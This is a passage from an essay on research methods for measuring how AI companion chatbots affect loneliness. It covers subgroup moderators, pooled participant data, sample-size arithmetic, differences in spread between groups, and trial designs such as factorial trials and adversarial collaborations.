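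Researchers often fail to separate the two kinds of comparison. Of the 82 meta-analyses that Fisher and colleagues examined, only 2% clearly relied on comparisons within trials. Siegel and colleagues cite a more recent review, in which researchers reported separating the two in 15 of 100 meta-analyses.

The finding that mental health chatbots produce larger benefits in clinical samples also comes from comparing different trials, so it is weak evidence that a given chatbot helps a depressed person more than someone without symptoms.

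Comparing subgroups within one trial is safer than comparing separate trials because the product, comparison group and questionnaire are the same. It still can't prove that the moderator itself causes the difference. Lonely participants may also be older or poorer, and researchers can't assign loneliness at random.

### Pooling the raw data

A meta-analysis of individual participant data uses each person's answers instead of each trial's published average. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2020), in *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions*, describe a two-stage version. Applied to companions, it would work like this:

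1. Reviewers ask every eligible team for one anonymous row per participant, with the person's group, traits, and loneliness before and after.
2. They convert the scores to a common scale and record traits in the same way.
3. They analyse each trial separately, to estimate how much the effect differs between, say, people who live alone and people who don't.
4. They average those differences across trials, giving more weight to the precise ones.

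In the third step, they fit this equation:

final loneliness = *a* + *b* × starting loneliness + *c* × lives alone + *d* × chatbot + *g* × (chatbot × lives alone) + error

"Chatbot" and "lives alone" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The chatbot's effect is *d* for people who live with others and *d* + *g* for people who live alone, so *g* is the moderator effect. Only *g* goes into the final average, which keeps differences between trials out of that average. A team that isn't allowed to share its data can calculate *g* itself and send it with its standard error.

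This approach has helped with the long-running question of whether people need a human to guide them through internet-based therapy for depression. Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021), in *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, obtained data on 9,751 people from 39 of 42 eligible trials. On average, people with guidance finished 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 than people without it. Guidance made little or no difference to people who started with mild symptoms (scores of 5 to 9), but people who started with higher scores did better with it. Among those with moderately severe depression, 55% halved their symptoms with guidance, compared with 40% without.

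A trial of mildly depressed people and a trial of severely depressed people could therefore disagree about guidance and both be right. Timing also mattered, as Karyotaki and colleagues found no significant difference between guided and unguided therapy six or twelve months after people joined the trials.

Only five of the 39 trials directly compared guided with unguided therapy. The others compared one or the other with a waiting list or usual care, so the analysis still relies partly on comparisons between different trials.

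Participant-level data also can't make up for missing trials. *Modifiers of effectiveness and deterioration, and prognostic factors of adherence* pooled such data from nine trials of internet programmes for depression around childbirth. The average benefit was 0.29 standard deviations, but it was no longer significant after two of three corrections for publication bias. The prediction interval ran from −0.25 to 0.82, so even with participant-level data, it was unclear whether a new programme would help.

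### How many people a moderator needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need the true effect to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With two equal groups and a standard error of 2 / √*n*, an effect of 0.2 requires:

*n* = (2.8 × 2 / 0.2)² = 784

About 800 people are enough. Now suppose that the chatbot reduces loneliness by 0.25 in people who live alone and by 0.15 in people who don't. The average is still 0.2, and the difference between the subgroups is 0.1. If each subgroup contains half the participants, the standard error of its effect is 2 / √(*n* / 2). The difference between two such effects has a standard error √2 times as large, which comes to 4 / √*n*:

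*n* = (2.8 × 4 / 0.1)² = 12,544

That is 16 times as many people, because the standard error has doubled, which quadruples the number needed, and the difference is half the size of the average effect, which quadruples it again. The total is slightly more than the 12,365 in the French trial and far more than in any other companion trial described here. If only one participant in ten lived alone, the trial would need about 35,000 people.

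Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial, as the French team planned to do. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.7, this adjustment cuts the required sample by about half. The French trial could then detect subgroup differences somewhat smaller than 0.1.

Researchers can also avoid splitting people into "high" and "low" groups. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) proposed comparing people who scored below 5 on the three-item loneliness scale with everyone else, which treats a score of 5 the same as a score of 9. If a moderator follows a bell curve and the effect changes steadily with it, using the full scores instead of a split at the middle reduces the required sample from 12,544 to about 8,000. Riley and colleagues cite a similar loss from splitting body mass index in trials with pregnant women,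 equivalent to discarding about a third of the data.

Fitting a straight line means assuming that a benefit changes steadily with a trait such as age or loneliness. When Riley and colleagues reanalysed blood pressure trials, a straight line showed no clear link between age and the benefit of treatment, but a curve showed that younger patients benefited least and that the benefit may also shrink in very old age. Similarly, if a companion chatbot helps moderately lonely people most, an analysis that allows only a straight line could miss that pattern.

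Small trials can detect moderators, but mostly those with large effects. Zhao's experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a moderator only if the moderator changed the effect by at least about 0.13 per standard deviation, which is more than the average effect. Its finding that long-standing ChatGPT users gained more from stopping is therefore worth replicating, but a replication will probably find a smaller difference.

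### What the spread of scores can show

Researchers can check whether a chatbot affects people differently without knowing which trait matters. If the chatbot changed everyone's loneliness by the same amount, the average would move but the spread of scores would stay the same. A significant difference in spread between randomly assigned groups is therefore a sign that the effect varies from person to person.

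The reverse does not hold, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot at the same moment. The spreads are related like this:

(spread with chatbot)² = (spread without)² + (spread of effects)² + 2 × *r* × (spread without) × (spread of effects)

*r* is the correlation between how lonely people would be without the chatbot and how much the chatbot changes their score. Suppose the spread without the chatbot is 1 and the spread of effects is 0.5, which is large. If *r* is −0.25, because lonelier people tend to benefit more, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 1. The two groups then have the same spread, even though the chatbot's effect varies greatly from person to person.

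A difference in spread between the two groups sets a minimum on how much the effect varies from person to person. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 in one group and 12 in the other, individual effects must have a standard deviation of at least 2 points.

Such figures can be hard to interpret. In the review by Karyotaki and colleagues, the standard deviation of final scores was 5.0 points after guided therapy and 6.4 on the waiting list. The smaller spread after therapy could mean that the most depressed people improved most. There is also a limit in the scale itself. PHQ-9 scores can't fall below zero, so they bunch together as people recover, which narrows the spread even if everyone benefits equally from treatment. The two groups also came partly from different trials.

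Comparing spreads also takes many participants. If a chatbot's effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are unrelated to how lonely people would be without it, a study needs about 1,260 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the wider spread. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the same chance requires about 41,000. The method could therefore detect strong amplification of people's existing emotional states, but would usually miss subtle variation.

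Researchers could learn how a particular person responds by switching that person several times between weeks with a chatbot and weeks without one. This works best when effects fade quickly. In Zhao's experiment, the reduction in loneliness was still there two weeks after people could use AI again, so the effects of one week might carry over into the next.

### Designs that could separate the explanations

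A factorial trial varies several things at once. Kirk and colleagues varied warmth, topic and memory, so every participant provided evidence about all three. A similar trial could vary both the amount of use and the chatbot's design, for example by giving people either a warm or a neutral companion and limiting them to either ten minutes or an hour a day. That would separate the effect of heavy use from the traits of people who choose to use chatbots heavily.

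A limit on chatbot use is easier to enforce than a minimum, and it avoids pushing anyone into heavy use. A limit only affects people who would otherwise exceed it, so researchers would have to recruit existing heavy users. They would also need a large sample to find out whether heavy use is worse with a warm chatbot, because they would be testing warmth as a moderator.

Including several comparison groups in one trial removes another source of false disagreement. In Karyotaki's review, guided therapy beat waiting lists by 3.3 points and usual care by 1.7. Two teams could easily have disagreed about how well the therapy worked when their trials differed only in what the other patients received. Li's trial is a good model because it compared the bot with both a journal and a human partner, using the same students, bot and questionnaire for each comparison.

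Results can be impossible to combine when studies use different questionnaires. Karyotaki and colleagues had to leave out 1,071 people, 11% of those whose data they had, because there was no established way to convert their depression scores to the PHQ-9. Researchers who study AI companions could avoid this by agreeing on one question about loneliness at that moment, one longer scale and a count of meetings with other people. If every team used these measures at the same times, such as straight after a chat, at four weeks and at six months, momentary relief and lasting change would no longer look like conflicting findings.

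Researchers can also register moderators in advance, as Fréget and colleagues did with five: loneliness at the start, remote working, gender, age and relationship status. They also wrote down rival predictions that talking to an AI might help people make sense of their problems or make them ruminate, and that it might support their relationships or replace them.

The results fit rumination and replacement better, since loneliness, depressive feelings and dinners alone all increased. But the researchers had made predictions in both directions, so the match is weaker evidence than if they had made a single risky prediction. Their plan corrects for testing several outcomes but doesn't mention correcting for testing several moderators, so one of the five could look important by chance.

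Researchers who disagree can also run a study together, which psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. Daniel Kahneman had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth had reported that it keeps rising. They reanalysed Killingsworth's data, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator, and concluded in 2023 that happiness levels off only among the least happy people, a difference between groups that an average had hidden.

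De Freitas and Li could do something similar. To settle their dispute over the brief meetings in Li's trial, they could randomly assign whether human pairs meet before texting. They could also measure loneliness straight after each conversation and at the end of two weeks. The two teams would have to agree in advance on the chatbot, the sample size and which results would count against each of them. Otherwise, the losing side could find a new objection to the design.
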